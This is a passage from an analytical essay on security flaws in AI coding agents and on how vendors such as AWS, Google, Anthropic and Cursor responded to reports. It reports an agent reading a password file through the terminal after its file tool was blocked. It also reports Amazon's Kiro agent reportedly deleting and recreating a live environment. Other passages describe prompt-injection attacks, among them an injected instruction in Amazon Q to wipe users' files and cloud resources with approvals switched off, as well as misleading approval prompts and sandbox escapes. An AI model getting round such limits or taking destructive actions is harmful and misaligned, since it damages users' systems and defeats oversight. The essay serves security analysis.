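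A vendor has an interest in calling its product's main weakness unavoidable. OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams that target people, and The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objected that this shifts responsibility onto users. People can learn to recognise scams, but only OpenAI can repair its model. The objection is fair about who should do the work, but it doesn't make the repair easier. The review of published defences described earlier supports OpenAI on how hard that repair is.

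A defence that usually works can still fail against someone who keeps trying. Suppose a defence stops 99% of attacks and each attempt is independent. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the vendor improves the defence to 99.9%, the chance falls to about 10%, but it returns to 63% after 1,000 attempts, and placing text in a thousand public projects takes little effort. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from failures will do better than these figures.

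Vendors therefore combine model training with other controls. A Google spokesperson told Lazzaro that Google trains Gemini to resist injection and also uses rules that can block an agent's planned action or prompt the user about it. The rules matter because models don't refuse reliably. Rehberger found that Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to run hostile code in Antigravity, but he eventually got past both models' refusals.

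### What reduces the harm anyway

To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs the agent to read hostile text, reach private data and send that data somewhere. Meta recommended in 2025 that an agent working without supervision should be able to do at most two of three things: read untrusted material, reach private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with the outside world. A coding agent on a developer's laptop can normally do all three. Removing one of these abilities protects the user even when the agent has been completely fooled, but it also limits what the agent can do.

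Narrower permissions limit what an attacker can gain. Willison advises developers to let an agent see only credentials for accounts outside the live system, with strict spending limits. But the agent then can't investigate a fault that occurs only in the live system, and someone has to set up and maintain the extra accounts.

Isolation applies to everything the agent runs. This matters because an agent that can run code has many ways around a limit on any single tool. PromptArmor found that when Antigravity's settings stopped its file-reading tool from opening a file of passwords, the agent read the file through the terminal. Antigravity also restricted its browser to a list of websites, but the default list included a site where anyone could collect data sent to them.

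An agent with no network connection can't leak data this way, but it also can't install a missing package or look up an error message. Allowing a few websites restores some usefulness but also some of the danger, because any site where strangers can post, such as a code repository or a discussion forum, can contain hostile text.

Stricter defaults protect people who never open the settings. Rehberger recommended turning off automatic execution in Antigravity and approving commands by hand. But stricter defaults also interrupt users more often, which causes the approval fatigue described earlier.

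A narrow default that works badly can also leave users with less protection than a slightly looser one that works. In the Google forum thread *"Agent Non-Workspace File Access" needed for the agent to work*, a user complained that Antigravity's agent couldn't reach files in the user's own project. After trying everything else, the user gave the agent access to the whole computer, while calling this an unacceptable security risk. This is one person's experience.

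### Why difficulty doesn't explain the defaults

Vendors facing the same technical problem have chosen different limits on what a manipulated agent can reach. Anthropic has done this within a single product, Claude Code. Its web sessions have the isolation and restricted credentials described earlier, and their network access is limited by default. When Claude Code runs on a developer's computer, the developer has to turn the sandbox on. The agent is equally easy to manipulate in both places, so something else must explain the difference in access.

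Prompt injection also doesn't easily explain Google's defaults. In early 2025, the preview of Copilot's agent mode required approval for every terminal command. Google released Antigravity about nine months later. Its recommended settings, according to PromptArmor, let the agent decide when a command needed review. Google had learned nothing in those months that made prompt injection less dangerous. It did turn off access to files outside the project by default, but terminal commands can still reach those files.

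The vendors' best defence is that isolation is also difficult. Anthropic controls its own servers, but a developer's laptop may run any of three operating systems and depend on local databases, private networks and unusual tools. Even Visual Studio Code's sandbox is still experimental on Windows. Shipping a fully isolated local agent in early 2025 would have taken a lot of work.

That explains some of the broad access in the first releases. But a vendor could still have offered its agent only on its own servers at first, or kept manual approval until its sandbox was ready. Any obstacle to doing so would have been commercial, arising from demand and competition.

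### What vendors disclose about testing

Internal test results would be the best evidence of what vendors knew before release, but few vendors publish them. Using information available up to the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents in their index, and no information about outside testing for 23. They could confirm outside testing only for Claude, ChatGPT and Codex.

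Vendors were somewhat more willing to describe what their agents could do. Nine of the 30 agents had published scores on capability tests, but many of those nine lacked comparable information on safety. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes developers as "withholding" evidence of their safety practices. The index cannot establish this, because Staufer and colleagues searched public documents and did not test the agents, so they could not tell whether a vendor had kept its results private or never done the tests. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 responses they sought contained substantive comments.

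Some vendors invite outsiders to look for flaws after release. The index records a reward scheme or a formal way to report vulnerabilities for 18 of the 30 agents. Antigravity's case suggests that the rules about what counts as a flaw limit how useful such a scheme can be.

Developer tools disclosed more about safety than most other agents in the index. Claude Code was the only product with public information in all eight safety categories. Codex and Claude Code were two of only four agents with their own system card, a document describing a product's risks and the tests its vendor ran. Nine agents, mainly command-line tools and browser agents, had documented sandboxes or virtual machines, so isolation was already practical for some products by the end of 2025.

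But IDEsaster also affected Claude Code. Publishing more about safety doesn't mean a vendor has tested for the right things. Staufer and colleagues found that few evaluations covered the whole agent, including its tools and surroundings, rather than the model alone. Testing only the model could not have exposed the IDEsaster flaws, because the last step of each attack happens in the editor.

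## Why do vendors respond differently to the same flaw?

Few vendors publish the results of their own tests, but researchers often publish how vendors responded to reported flaws. These responses are most informative when one researcher reports the same flaw to several vendors within a few weeks, because differences in their responses then come mostly from the vendors themselves. This is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison, since nobody can release the same agent twice under different incentives.

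A vendor that has read the report can't have missed the risk, and the flaw isn't too difficult to fix if a rival removes it within weeks. A vendor that still leaves the flaw in place either hasn't got round to fixing it or doesn't think that's its job. Competition, demand and cost-shifting could each lead to this.

### Six agents and a misleading prompt

On 8 July 2026, the cloud-security company Wiz published *GhostApproval*, which describes how the approval prompt in several coding agents did not show the file the agent would really change. Wiz had reported the problem to six vendors between 12 February and 5 March. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* says there is no evidence that anyone used the flaw in a real attack. The dates below come from Wiz's timeline.

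| Vendor and product | Reported (2026) | First reply | Outcome | Days from report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, Amazon Q Developer | 5 March | 6 March | Fixed 27 May | 83 |
| Google, Antigravity | 26 February | 26 February | Fixed 22 May | 85 |
| Anysphere, Cursor | 27 February | 2 March | Fixed 5 June | 98 |
| Augment | 12 and 14 February | 24 February | No fix by 8 July | None |
| Cognition, Windsurf | 2 March | 23 June | No fix by 8 July | None |
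| Anthropic, Claude Code | 14 February | 15 February | Closed as outside the threat model | None |

All six products had the flaw, although programmers have known about the underlying weakness for decades. This suggests the vendors missed it. Wiz adds that the tools are new and that vendors are releasing them quickly to win customers while demand is high, which would make oversights more likely. Wiz's point about speed is an inference, since it saw the products but not the vendors' schedules.

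AWS and Google took almost the same time to fix the flaw, 83 and 85 days. Both finished just under the 90 days that security researchers commonly give a vendor before publishing. Wiz's timeline mentions no deadline, but if the vendors expected one, that custom may explain their timing more than the amount of work did. Cognition took 113 days just to acknowledge the report.

The six products handled approval differently. Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity asked for approval before changing a file but named the wrong one. Amazon Q and Windsurf changed the file and then offered to undo the change, while Augment didn't ask at all. Augment and Cognition, which owns Windsurf, therefore had to make their agents stop and wait for approval, not just correct the wording of a prompt. Many users dislike waiting, which may have slowed the two companies' fixes. But AWS had a similar task with Amazon Q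 and completed it in under three months.

Wiz sells a product that detects this kind of attack, and Google agreed in 2025 to buy Wiz. Wiz's remark that Google "engaged constructively" therefore deserves less weight than the dates, because Google's rivals could dispute any date that was wrong.

### When did Claude Code start showing the real file?

Anthropic closed Wiz's report within a day. It replied that the user had already trusted the folder and then approved the edit, so the case fell outside its threat model. It marked the report "Informative", a label for reports that contain useful information but don't require a fix.

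Wiz later noticed that Claude Code did warn users about such edits, at least from version 2.1.173. Wiz asked whether its report had prompted the change, and Anthropic declined to comment. On 7 July, the day before publication, Anthropic told Wiz that, after an internal security review, it had shipped the warning in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before the report. The refusal to comment had been an automatic reply.

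Wiz lists Claude Code 2.1.42 among the affected products. That release came after 2.1.32, so by Anthropic's account it should have included the warning. Wiz labels the Windsurf version as tested but not the Claude Code version, so its researchers may have used a different one. If they did test 2.1.42, the warning evidently didn't appear, because they describe a prompt that named only the harmless-looking file. Forkast, a news site, reports that the flaw was fixed in version 2.1.64 and has its own CVE. Wiz lists no CVE for Claude Code, even in the text it updated after hearing from Anthropic.

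Anthropic's two answers are hard to reconcile. If the warning already existed in February, the company could simply have replied that it had fixed the problem. Whoever handled the report apparently didn't know that, or looked no further once the threat model seemed to settle the matter. But other people at Anthropic had thought the missing information important enough to add. A vendor's engineers may think much more is worth fixing than its threat model covers.

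### What had the user agreed to?

Anthropic has good reasons for its position. Claude Code asks the user to trust the folder and later to approve the edit, and the user agrees both times. Once a developer trusts a hostile project, it has many other ways to do damage, since running its tests executes its code. A vendor that promised to keep people safe inside a hostile folder would probably break that promise. Anthropic's rule at least tells developers that they are responsible once they accept the trust dialog, and the company applied the same rule when it rejected Adversa AI's TrustFall report.

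Wiz objects that consent requires accurate information, and that a person who sees the name of one file can't meaningfully agree to a change in another. In Wiz's test of Claude Code, the model's written reasoning identified the real file before the prompt appeared, so the information was available but the product didn't show it to the person deciding. Wiz calls this a question of design philosophy and doesn't claim a definitive answer, though it points out that AWS, Google and Cursor all treated the behaviour as a vulnerability.

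Anderson and Moore's principle that liability should fall on whoever can best manage a risk supports each side on a different point. A developer knows more than Anthropic about whether a project's author is trustworthy. But only the tool can show the developer which file an edit will change when they decide whether to approve it. The developer had also trusted one folder, and the file was outside it. If trusting a folder covered everything the agent might do afterwards, approval prompts would have no security purpose, and Anthropic wouldn't have needed to add a warning to them.

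Better wording would help only people who read prompts carefully, and Anthropic's own tester study suggests that few do. Yet Anthropic's threat model depends on users reading carefully, because it treats their review as the last defence.

### Cursor's two answers

Cursor also initially rejected a related report. Itay Ravia's AI security research team at Cato Networks, a network-security company, found two flaws that let hostile text lead Cursor's agent to change files outside the project and escape its sandbox. According to *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026), the team reported the flaws on 19 February 2026. Four days later, Cursor replied that its threat model did not cover the misuse of MCP servers, even when the server was an ordinary connection to a well-known product.

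On 26 February, Cato took both reports directly to Cursor's security team, which reopened them. Cursor 3.0 fixed both flaws when it came out on 2 April, six weeks after the first report. Cursor didn't confirm the second fix to Cato until 1 June.

Cursor's first answer doesn't seem to have been settled policy. In July 2025, Cursor had already fixed another flaw that an attacker could exploit through outside data from an MCP server (The Hacker News, 2025). The same research team, then part of Aim Security, found that flaw, which has a CVE. More likely, the first person to read the 2026 report applied a written rule, while the security team looked at how much damage the flaws could do.

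Google had also reopened Mindgard's report on Antigravity after Mindgard objected. So whether a vendor fixes a flaw can depend on how persistent the researcher is. Wiz's timeline records no appeal against Anthropic's decision, so nobody knows whether Anthropic's security specialists would have overruled it.

Wiz and Cato cite the same catalogue number, CVE-2026-50549, for the flaws they found in Cursor. MITRE's *CVE-2026-50549* (2026), the official entry, describes an agent writing outside the project "without approval". That matches Cato's finding better than Wiz's, in which the user approves the edit. The two flaws are similar enough that one repair may have fixed both, and Cursor seems to have used one number for them.

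The overlap affects Cursor's place in the comparison. Wiz dates the fix to 5 June, the day Cato says the flaws received their numbers, but also says the fix is in version 3.0. If Ravia's release date for that version is right, Cursor fixed the misleading prompt 34 days after Wiz reported it, not 98, which would make it the fastest of the three vendors instead of the slowest. Cursor also had a head start, because Cato's report arrived eight days before Wiz's.

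### A version lock that didn't hold

*Plugin4Shell*, which the security start-up AIR published on 17 September 2026, adds Microsoft and OpenAI to the comparison. Many agents accept plugins, add-ons that give them new abilities, and a plugin marketplace can lock each one to a version that someone has reviewed. AIR reported that four agents didn't check that they had received the locked version. Someone who controlled a plugin's source could therefore replace the reviewed code without the user noticing.

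AIR told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages in late September.

| Agent | Vendor's response | What the vendor's public notes say |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in a release dated 16 June | Nothing about the fix |
| Codex | Fixed; AIR verified this on 12 August | The changelog names the new check |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | No matching entry |
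| Gemini CLI | Google confirmed on 4 August that it would not fix the flaw | Google moved consumer users to another tool in June |

*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the repair takes one line of code. It doesn't interrupt users or remove anything they want, so neither difficulty nor demand explains why Copilot still lacked it. It was also harder for GitHub than for Anthropic to blame users, because GitHub's documentation says that a locked plugin is immune to later changes in its source. A developer who relied on that statement was not careless.

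Competition could explain the delay indirectly. GitHub's engineers were under pressure to catch up with Claude Code and Cursor while their service had repeated outages, so they may not have got to a report about plugins. But OpenAI was competing just as hard and still fixed Codex. Microsoft hasn't explained the delay, which could equally have been an ordinary mistake, such as sending the report to the wrong team.

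AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and says customers who use them were unaffected, so it gains from making other marketplaces look unsafe. Anthropic's and OpenAI's fixes confirm that the flaw was real, but not AIR's claim that it left millions of agents vulnerable. That figure also doesn't measure how many attackers could have controlled a plugin that people used.

### When there is no user to blame

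Vendors seem to agree more readily that a flaw needs fixing when the user hasn't approved anything. AISLE, a security company, found that a link could run commands in Cursor, VS Code and Antigravity without the user's confirmation, and all three products now have a fix. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* covers flaws in Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's agents that let one hostile bug report on GitHub take over an automated task. All three companies released mitigations, and Anthropic gave its flaw a CVE. Nobody is present to approve actions in an automated task, so a vendor can't say the user accepted the risk.

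The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) describes a larger comparison, made public on 2 September 2026. The security company Manifold had found eight related flaws in seven command-line agents. The flaws let a project's own settings make an agent run a command outside its sandbox without an approval prompt. The makers of Claude Code, Cursor and the open-source agent goose had shipped fixes, and OpenAI had fixed the same kind of flaw in Codex. When Manifold tested again on 1 September, the attack still worked on Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build, and by a second route on Claude Code.

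In Claude Code, the command could run before the user answered the folder-trust dialog. Anthropic decided to fix that flaw but rejected Wiz's report. The two decisions are consistent because Anthropic accepts responsibility for what happens before a user trusts a folder and much less responsibility for what happens afterwards. A competitor could dispute that boundary, but Anthropic did not invent it to avoid Wiz's report.

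Accepting responsibility didn't keep the flaw fixed, though. According to the software company Sonar, Anthropic changed Claude Code's startup in November 2025 to stop this behaviour, but Manifold found it again in a version from June 2026. Sonar also noted that similar ways around the trust dialogs in VS Code and JetBrains editors have CVEs from 2021 and 2022, so the makers of the new agents could have read about the danger before they wrote any code. If they missed it, a longer review might have caught it.

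User consent explains why vendors formally reject reports, but not why they are slow to fix flaws. Augment's agent hadn't shown an approval prompt, so the company couldn't point to one, and it still had no fix after nearly five months. Ownership doesn't explain the different responses well either. By September, SpaceX owned both Cursor, which had a fix for Manifold's flaw, and Grok Build, which did not.

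### What a vendor gains by narrowing its responsibility

A vendor writes its own threat model, so it has considerable control over how many flaws it must address. If it accepts a report, its engineers have to fix the flaw and test the fix, and it may owe the researcher a reward. Accepting a report also sets a precedent. If Anthropic had accepted Wiz's report as a vulnerability, other researchers could have asked it to treat every misleading prompt in a trusted folder the same way. Closing the report avoided that precedent, even if Anthropic's engineers were already improving the prompt.

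Vendors have good reasons to limit what a bug bounty covers. If a company paid for every way a hostile project could mislead an agent, it might receive hundreds of variations on prompt injection, which it can't fully fix, and its staff would have less time for flaws they could repair. But the limit also saves the vendor money when a flaw is easy to repair, as the one Mindgard found was.

Payment doesn't guarantee a repair either. Cymulate's *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* describes related flaws in Cursor's command-line tool, AWS's Kiro, the Codex desktop app and Gemini CLI. Cymulate, which sells security testing, says that one vendor paid a reward but put off the fix, that most of the others closed its reports without serious discussion, and that only GitHub examined its report properly. By this account, at least two of AWS, Google and Cursor closed Cymulate's reports, although all three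 fixed the flaw that Wiz found. In AIR's account, however, GitHub was the only vendor with no reported fix, in its case for Copilot.

A CVE creates further problems for the vendor. Large companies use software that checks their installed programs against the catalogue, so a new entry can lead to urgent updates and awkward questions from customers. The entry also stays on the vendor's public record, where a buyer may count it against the product. A vendor can avoid all of this by fixing the flaw quietly, but that leaves people exposed if they are still running the old version and don't know they need to update.

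Several vendors have kept flaws in their agents out of the CVE catalogue. In *It's not a bug, it's spec*, the developer Kwon reports that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft declined to issue CVEs for one class of flaw because changing the relevant settings file required the user's explicit permission. Kwon replies that installing the editor often counts as giving that permission. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* criticises the same three companies for paying researchers without telling the public about the flaws. It argues that an access token stolen through prompt injection can do as much damage as one stolen through a conventional bug.

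However, vendors don't fully control the catalogue. Phoenix Security's *Claude Code leak to vulnerability* describes two reports that Anthropic closed as "Informative", even though both flaws have CVEs. Anthropic compared the behaviour to a long-standing feature of Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code. Phoenix Security answered that this feature had led to seven CVEs since 2020, and that Git's developers had added protections after each one. A comparison with older software can therefore weaken a vendor's case if the older software's developers treated the same behaviour as a flaw.

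A company may also announce one flaw but not another. OpenAI published three CVEs for the flaws in Codex that resembled Manifold's, and credited three separate research groups. Yet Digital Matters found no CVE from OpenAI or the other three vendors for the plugin flaw. AWS listed no CVE in its October 2025 bulletin on Amazon Q and Kiro, but it did assign one to the flaw Wiz reported, four weeks after fixing it.

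Even when a vendor uses the catalogue, the entry can appear late. *CVE-2026-50548* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, dates the entry for Cato's other finding to 25 June, twelve weeks after Cursor released the repaired version. Delay can protect users who haven't updated, because attackers also read the catalogue. But during those twelve weeks, a company deciding whether to postpone the update couldn't learn about the flaw from the catalogue.

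Unannounced fixes can also hurt the vendor. Anthropic fixed the plugin flaw within weeks, faster than any of the other three vendors, but customers couldn't learn this from the Claude Code release notes, which covered connection problems, scrolling and loading speed. If Anthropic's account of the file warning is correct, it lost credit for that too, because Wiz recorded the case as a rejection.

### Does the kind of company matter?

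Size is the most obvious difference among the six vendors that Wiz contacted, but it doesn't fully explain their responses. Amazon and Google have large security teams and fixed the flaw, while Augment and Cognition are much smaller and had not fixed it. A start-up may have only a few engineers who can make the repair, and it has less money at stake if a customer sues. But Cursor's maker is also far smaller than Amazon, and it may have been the quickest. Microsoft is larger than all of them except perhaps Google, yet Copilot had no reported fix for the plugin flaw.

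Market position doesn't explain the differences any better. If competition makes vendors careless, those losing customers should be the worst at fixing flaws. Cursor lost a third of its share of developers in the first half of 2026, yet during those months it fixed the flaw Wiz reported and both that Cato reported. Anthropic, whose share was growing fastest, rejected Wiz's report. A popular vendor may be able to refuse a fix because few customers would leave over a single prompt, but that explanation is closer to cost-shifting than to competition. It also doesn't fit Anthropic's later decision to fix the plugin flaw promptly, when it was at least as popular.

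Vendors might also face pressure to act from business customers, whose security staff read reports like these. AWS and Google sell cloud services mainly to businesses, and Cursor says that more than half of the Fortune 500 use its editor. Anthropic and Microsoft have many business customers too, so this pressure doesn't explain why some vendors fixed flaws and others didn't. It might explain why AWS announced its fix with a bulletin, a CVE and instructions for companies that block automatic updates.

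Six vendors are too few to test any of these ideas properly. Suppose three of the six had fixed the flaw by chance. Four of the 20 possible sets of three vendors include both Amazon and Google, so the two giants would both look diligent one time in five.

Testing enough explanations also makes it easy to find a pattern by coincidence. If exactly three of the vendors share a trait, there are 20 possible sets of three, and two of them match the results perfectly: the three vendors that dealt with the problem and the three that did not. Someone who checked five unrelated traits of this kind would have about a 41% chance of finding at least one perfect match by coincidence. The results also depend on how one classifies Anthropic. If its warning worked from 5 February, four vendors had dealt with the problem by July, rather than three.

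Published comparisons probably also exaggerate how often vendors disagree, because a flaw that every vendor quietly fixed in a week would attract less attention than one a famous company refused to fix.

One vendor's answers to different reports are better evidence, because its size and customers change little within a few months. Google fixed the misleading prompt in Antigravity in May, then confirmed in August that it wouldn't make a one-line repair to Gemini CLI, which left people still using that tool at risk. Google was promoting Antigravity and retiring Gemini CLI. Its interest in each product predicts those answers better than the difficulty of the repairs does.

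## What happened when agents could reach cloud accounts and production systems?

Most of the flaws described so far threaten one developer's machine. An agent with access to a cloud account can also delete servers and databases that thousands of people depend on, and those servers sometimes belong to the company that made the agent. In July 2025, Amazon shipped a version of its coding assistant that contained an outsider's instruction to destroy customers' data. Five months later, Amazon's own engineers let an agent change a live AWS system, and part of the service went down. Amazon had good reason to prevent both incidents, since AWS earns about 60% of the company's operating profit, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

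### A destructive instruction in Amazon Q

The Amazon Q Developer extension adds Amazon's agent to VS Code. By July 2025, developers had installed it more than 964,000 times, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025). AWS keeps the code in a public repository, where anyone can propose a change. On 13 July, an outsider who had gained write access to the repository added an instruction for an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. AWS released the altered code to customers four days later, in version 1.84.0.

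Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* traces the incident through public repository records. The added code was meant to start Amazon's command-line agent with its approval prompts switched off, so the user would have had no chance to refuse. A syntax error, rather than AWS's controls, kept the code from harming customers. The outsider who added it told 404 Media, the news site that broke the story, that they wanted to expose Amazon's AI "security theater", and claimed to have broken the code on purpose.

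Several of those controls failed in turn. AWS (2025) attributes the weakness to how it used CodeBuild, its service for compiling and testing code. CodeBuild could automatically run code that a stranger had proposed, and that code could extract the access token that connected CodeBuild to the repository. The exposure was more serious because the token could write to the repository as well as read it. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) calls the token "inappropriately scoped".

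Testing didn't catch the change either, because the hostile code was active only in release builds. The release process included it automatically. Nobody at AWS seems to have noticed it in the four days before release, although a single person comparing the new version with the old might have caught it. When AWS removed the code, three people reviewed the removal, which Zenity Labs found was unusual for that repository.

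Matt Moore, chief technology officer of the security company Chainguard, argues that AI "wasn't the problem. It was the bait." In The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach*, he blames a leaked credential and weak protection of the build system, and he is right about how the attacker got in. Someone with the same access could have shipped an ordinary program that deleted files, and such attacks are older than AI agents.

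The agent made the attacker's job easier. Someone writing an ordinary deletion program has to specify what to delete, but this attacker could describe the goal in a few sentences and leave the agent to find the user's files and cloud accounts. The agent would also have had whatever credentials the developer's tools normally use. This broad access didn't cause the breach, but it increased the possible damage.

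The problem had a known solution, since limiting a token to the permissions it needs is routine. AWS may also have already known about the weakness. A spokesperson told SC Media that someone had tried to exploit "a known issue" in two repositories. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had reported the CodeBuild weakness to AWS, but AWS didn't say when. It is therefore unclear whether AWS knew about the weakness before 13 July and hadn't yet protected its own projects, or learned of it only later.

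### When AWS told its customers

AWS fixed the extension quickly, removing the hostile code on 18 July and releasing version 1.85.0 that evening Pacific time (early 19 July UTC). Version 1.84.0 had been the current release for about 31 hours. The number of people who installed it is unknown, but even 1% of all installs would be more than 9,600.

AWS did not announce the problem when it released the fix, and Tom's Hardware describes the bad version as "silently replaced". 404 Media reported the problem on the morning of 23 July. AWS issued a bulletin about 11 hours later, nearly five days after the fix.

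In the first version of that bulletin, preserved on a note-sharing site, AWS wrote that someone had "attempted" a change and that the issue "did not affect any production services or end-users". On 25 July, AWS replaced this with an admission that it had distributed the malicious code with the extension. It added the date of the update but kept 23 July as the publication date, so someone who reads only the current version could easily think that AWS had admitted this on the first day. GCVE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025) records that the CVE entry followed on 30 July, under a title that calls the script "inert".

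Corey Quinn, who writes the newsletter Last Week in AWS, doubted that Amazon could know that no customer was harmed. The instruction told the agent to record its deletions in a file on the user's machine, which AWS couldn't inspect. But AWS shouldn't have needed to inspect a million computers, because a syntax error should stop the same code on all of them. AWS, or anyone else who had kept version 1.84.0, could check a single copy.

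Quinn's complaint about AWS's silence is harder to answer. Kevin McLaughlin of The Information pointed out that an earlier notice would have let customers check their computers immediately, and that AWS had not explained on the record why it waited. A former AWS manager told him that the silence was arguably a bigger mistake than the malicious code.

AWS had one plausible reason to wait. Other companies used CodeBuild in the same way, and a full explanation could have shown attackers how to get into their repositories before AWS had added protection. But AWS could have told customers to remove version 1.84.0 without explaining how the code got there. By staying silent, AWS left customers with a risk they didn't know about and spared itself some embarrassment. That fits the cost-shifting explanation, though the quick repair suggests that AWS took the danger seriously.

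### Did AWS's practice change?

After the incident, AWS added protection to CodeBuild against the extraction of access tokens, but a month later it turned out to have missed one place where the token was stored. Prompted by the Amazon Q incident, Wiz's researchers looked for other AWS repositories that automatically built outsiders' code. Wiz's *CodeBreach* describes four where AWS had restricted automatic builds to trusted contributors, but had written the restriction so loosely that some outsiders' accounts also passed.

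The possible damage was much greater this time because one of the four repositories held a programming library that the AWS console uses and that Wiz found in 66% of cloud environments. Wiz gained administrator control of that repository and then stopped. An attacker could have tried to place hostile code in the console, where customers manage their accounts.

AWS fixed the restrictions within 48 hours of Wiz's report on 25 August 2025. According to AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026), the company also checked all its other open-source repositories for the same mistake and found no sign that anyone else had used it. A check that broad in July would probably have found the four repositories. After the first incident, Zenity co-founder Michael Bargury had told The Stack that the original weakness extended well beyond the two repositories AWS had named. Wiz found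 a different mistake, but its findings support his view that AWS had defined the problem too narrowly.

In April 2026, Wiz found a flaw in Amazon Q itself, which would start MCP servers defined in a project's files. An attacker could therefore use a malicious project to run a program with the developer's cloud credentials as soon as the developer opened the folder and used Amazon Q. The flaw, CVE-2026-12957, affected Amazon's plugins for four editors and has a severity score of 8.5 out of 10. No one is known to have exploited it, according to The Hacker News (2026).

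AWS and Wiz disagree about what the developer had consented to. Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* says that Amazon Q didn't check whether the developer trusted the folder. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) says that the attack requires the developer to trust the folder when prompted. They agree on the remedy, a separate prompt that shows the server's command and lets the developer reject it.

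As AWS described it, this situation was almost the same as TrustFall, which Anthropic rejected because the user had already trusted the folder. AWS accepted responsibility, fixed the flaw in 22 days and assigned a CVE, and it was willing to add an interruption that Anthropic had left out.

But AWS should have been able to find the flaw without Wiz's help. Similar flaws in Cursor and Claude Code have CVE numbers from 2025, and one in VS Code itself dates from 2020, so by 2026 anyone reviewing how Amazon Q handled project files had several public examples to check against. The consent prompt also solves only part of the problem, since a developer who approves a hostile server may still give it every credential on the machine. Wiz recommends giving such programs only what they need.

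Kiro has also repeatedly had one kind of flaw. In June 2026, ten months after its partial fix for Kiro's settings files, AWS published CVE-2026-10591. The title in GCVE's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) describes insufficient limits on writing to "execution-sensitive paths", which are places where a changed file can cause code to run. A vendor that had simply missed this risk in 2025 would likely look for related cases after the first report. AWS either didn't look widely enough or found them difficult to close.

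AWS's announcements do not show a steady improvement in speed.

| Problem | Repaired | AWS bulletin | Days between | CVE in the bulletin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive instruction in Amazon Q | 18 July 2025 | 23 July 2025 | 5 | Added on 25 July |
| Amazon Q commands that ran without confirmation | 17 and 29 July 2025 | 7 October 2025 | 82 and 70 | No |
| Build restrictions in four repositories | 27 August 2025 | 15 January 2026 | 141 | No |
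| Amazon Q starting a project's MCP servers | 12 May 2026 | 23 June 2026 | 42 | Yes |

The July 2025 announcement drew the most criticism, although it had the shortest delay. In that case, AWS had already delivered hostile code to customers, who needed to remove it. In the two later cases, nobody outside the research teams is known to have used the flaws, and a delay gives customers time to update before attackers learn about them. Amazon Q's language server, which had the MCP flaw, also normally updates itself.

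AWS has improved in other ways. It published its 2026 bulletin three days before Wiz's article, rather than hours after a news story, as it had before. It also assigned CVE numbers to the 2026 flaws in both Amazon Q and Kiro, which it had not done in its October 2025 bulletin on the same products. AWS now appears to treat reported flaws in its agents more like those in its other software, but it still relies on outsiders to find many of them.

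### Kiro and the Cost Explorer interruption

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, stopped working in one region. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro make changes to the system. Amazon replied the same day and later published a rebuttal on its website. The newspaper and Amazon disagree mainly about which of the facts counts as the cause of the outage.

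| Question | Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong? | Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" | An engineer's role had broader permissions than expected |
| How long did it last? | 13 hours | It was "brief" |
| What stopped working? | A system used by customers | Cost Explorer, in one of two regions in mainland China |
| Why was the change possible? | Kiro had the engineer's permissions, and no second person had to approve | Misconfigured access, which any tool or manual action could have exposed |
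| Was there another incident? | Yes, involving Amazon Q Developer | No second event affected AWS |

The Decoder reports that the Financial Times spoke to four people about the December interruption. Amazon says that no customer contacted it about the problem, and that its computing, storage, database and AI services kept working. It does not give its own figure for how long the interruption lasted. Losing a cost-tracking tool for 13 hours is a nuisance, but much less serious than losing servers for that long.

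Amazon told the newspaper it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved". The excessive permissions made the deletion possible but don't explain the decision to delete. A person fixing a fault in a live system would usually try smaller repairs before deleting the whole environment, although people have made mistakes just as bad. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that errors were more common with AI tools. Comparing error rates would require the number of errors and the number of changes made by agents and by people, and Amazon published neither.

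Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before acting. Either the engineer must have approved the deletion, or someone had chosen to let Kiro act alone. In both cases, the authorisation prompt, Amazon's main evidence that Kiro was safe, didn't prevent the deletion. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers in both incidents had let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention", and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

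The disagreement over the second incident may partly be about wording. Amazon first said the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Its later post calls the claim that a second event "impacted AWS" entirely false. Both statements could be true if an agent had disrupted something internal or in another part of Amazon. GeekWire noted that, according to the Financial Times, Amazon had acknowledged a second incident.

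After December, AWS required a second person to review access to production, meaning the live systems that customers use, and gave staff more training. The Decoder considers this hard to square with the claim that user error was the whole cause, though peer review is also a sensible response to human error. According to the Financial Times, AWS normally required a second approval for changes like these, but engineers working through the agents had not needed one. AWS had treated the agent as part of the engineer, and so gave a less predictable system access to production under rules written for people.

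### When the vendor is its own customer

AWS bore most of the damage from the Cost Explorer interruption and had little opportunity to shift it to anyone else, because it made the agent, ran the system that failed and employed the people who had to restore it. Some customers in China temporarily lost a reporting tool, but the vendor's share of the damage, as defined in the earlier model of review time, was close to 1.

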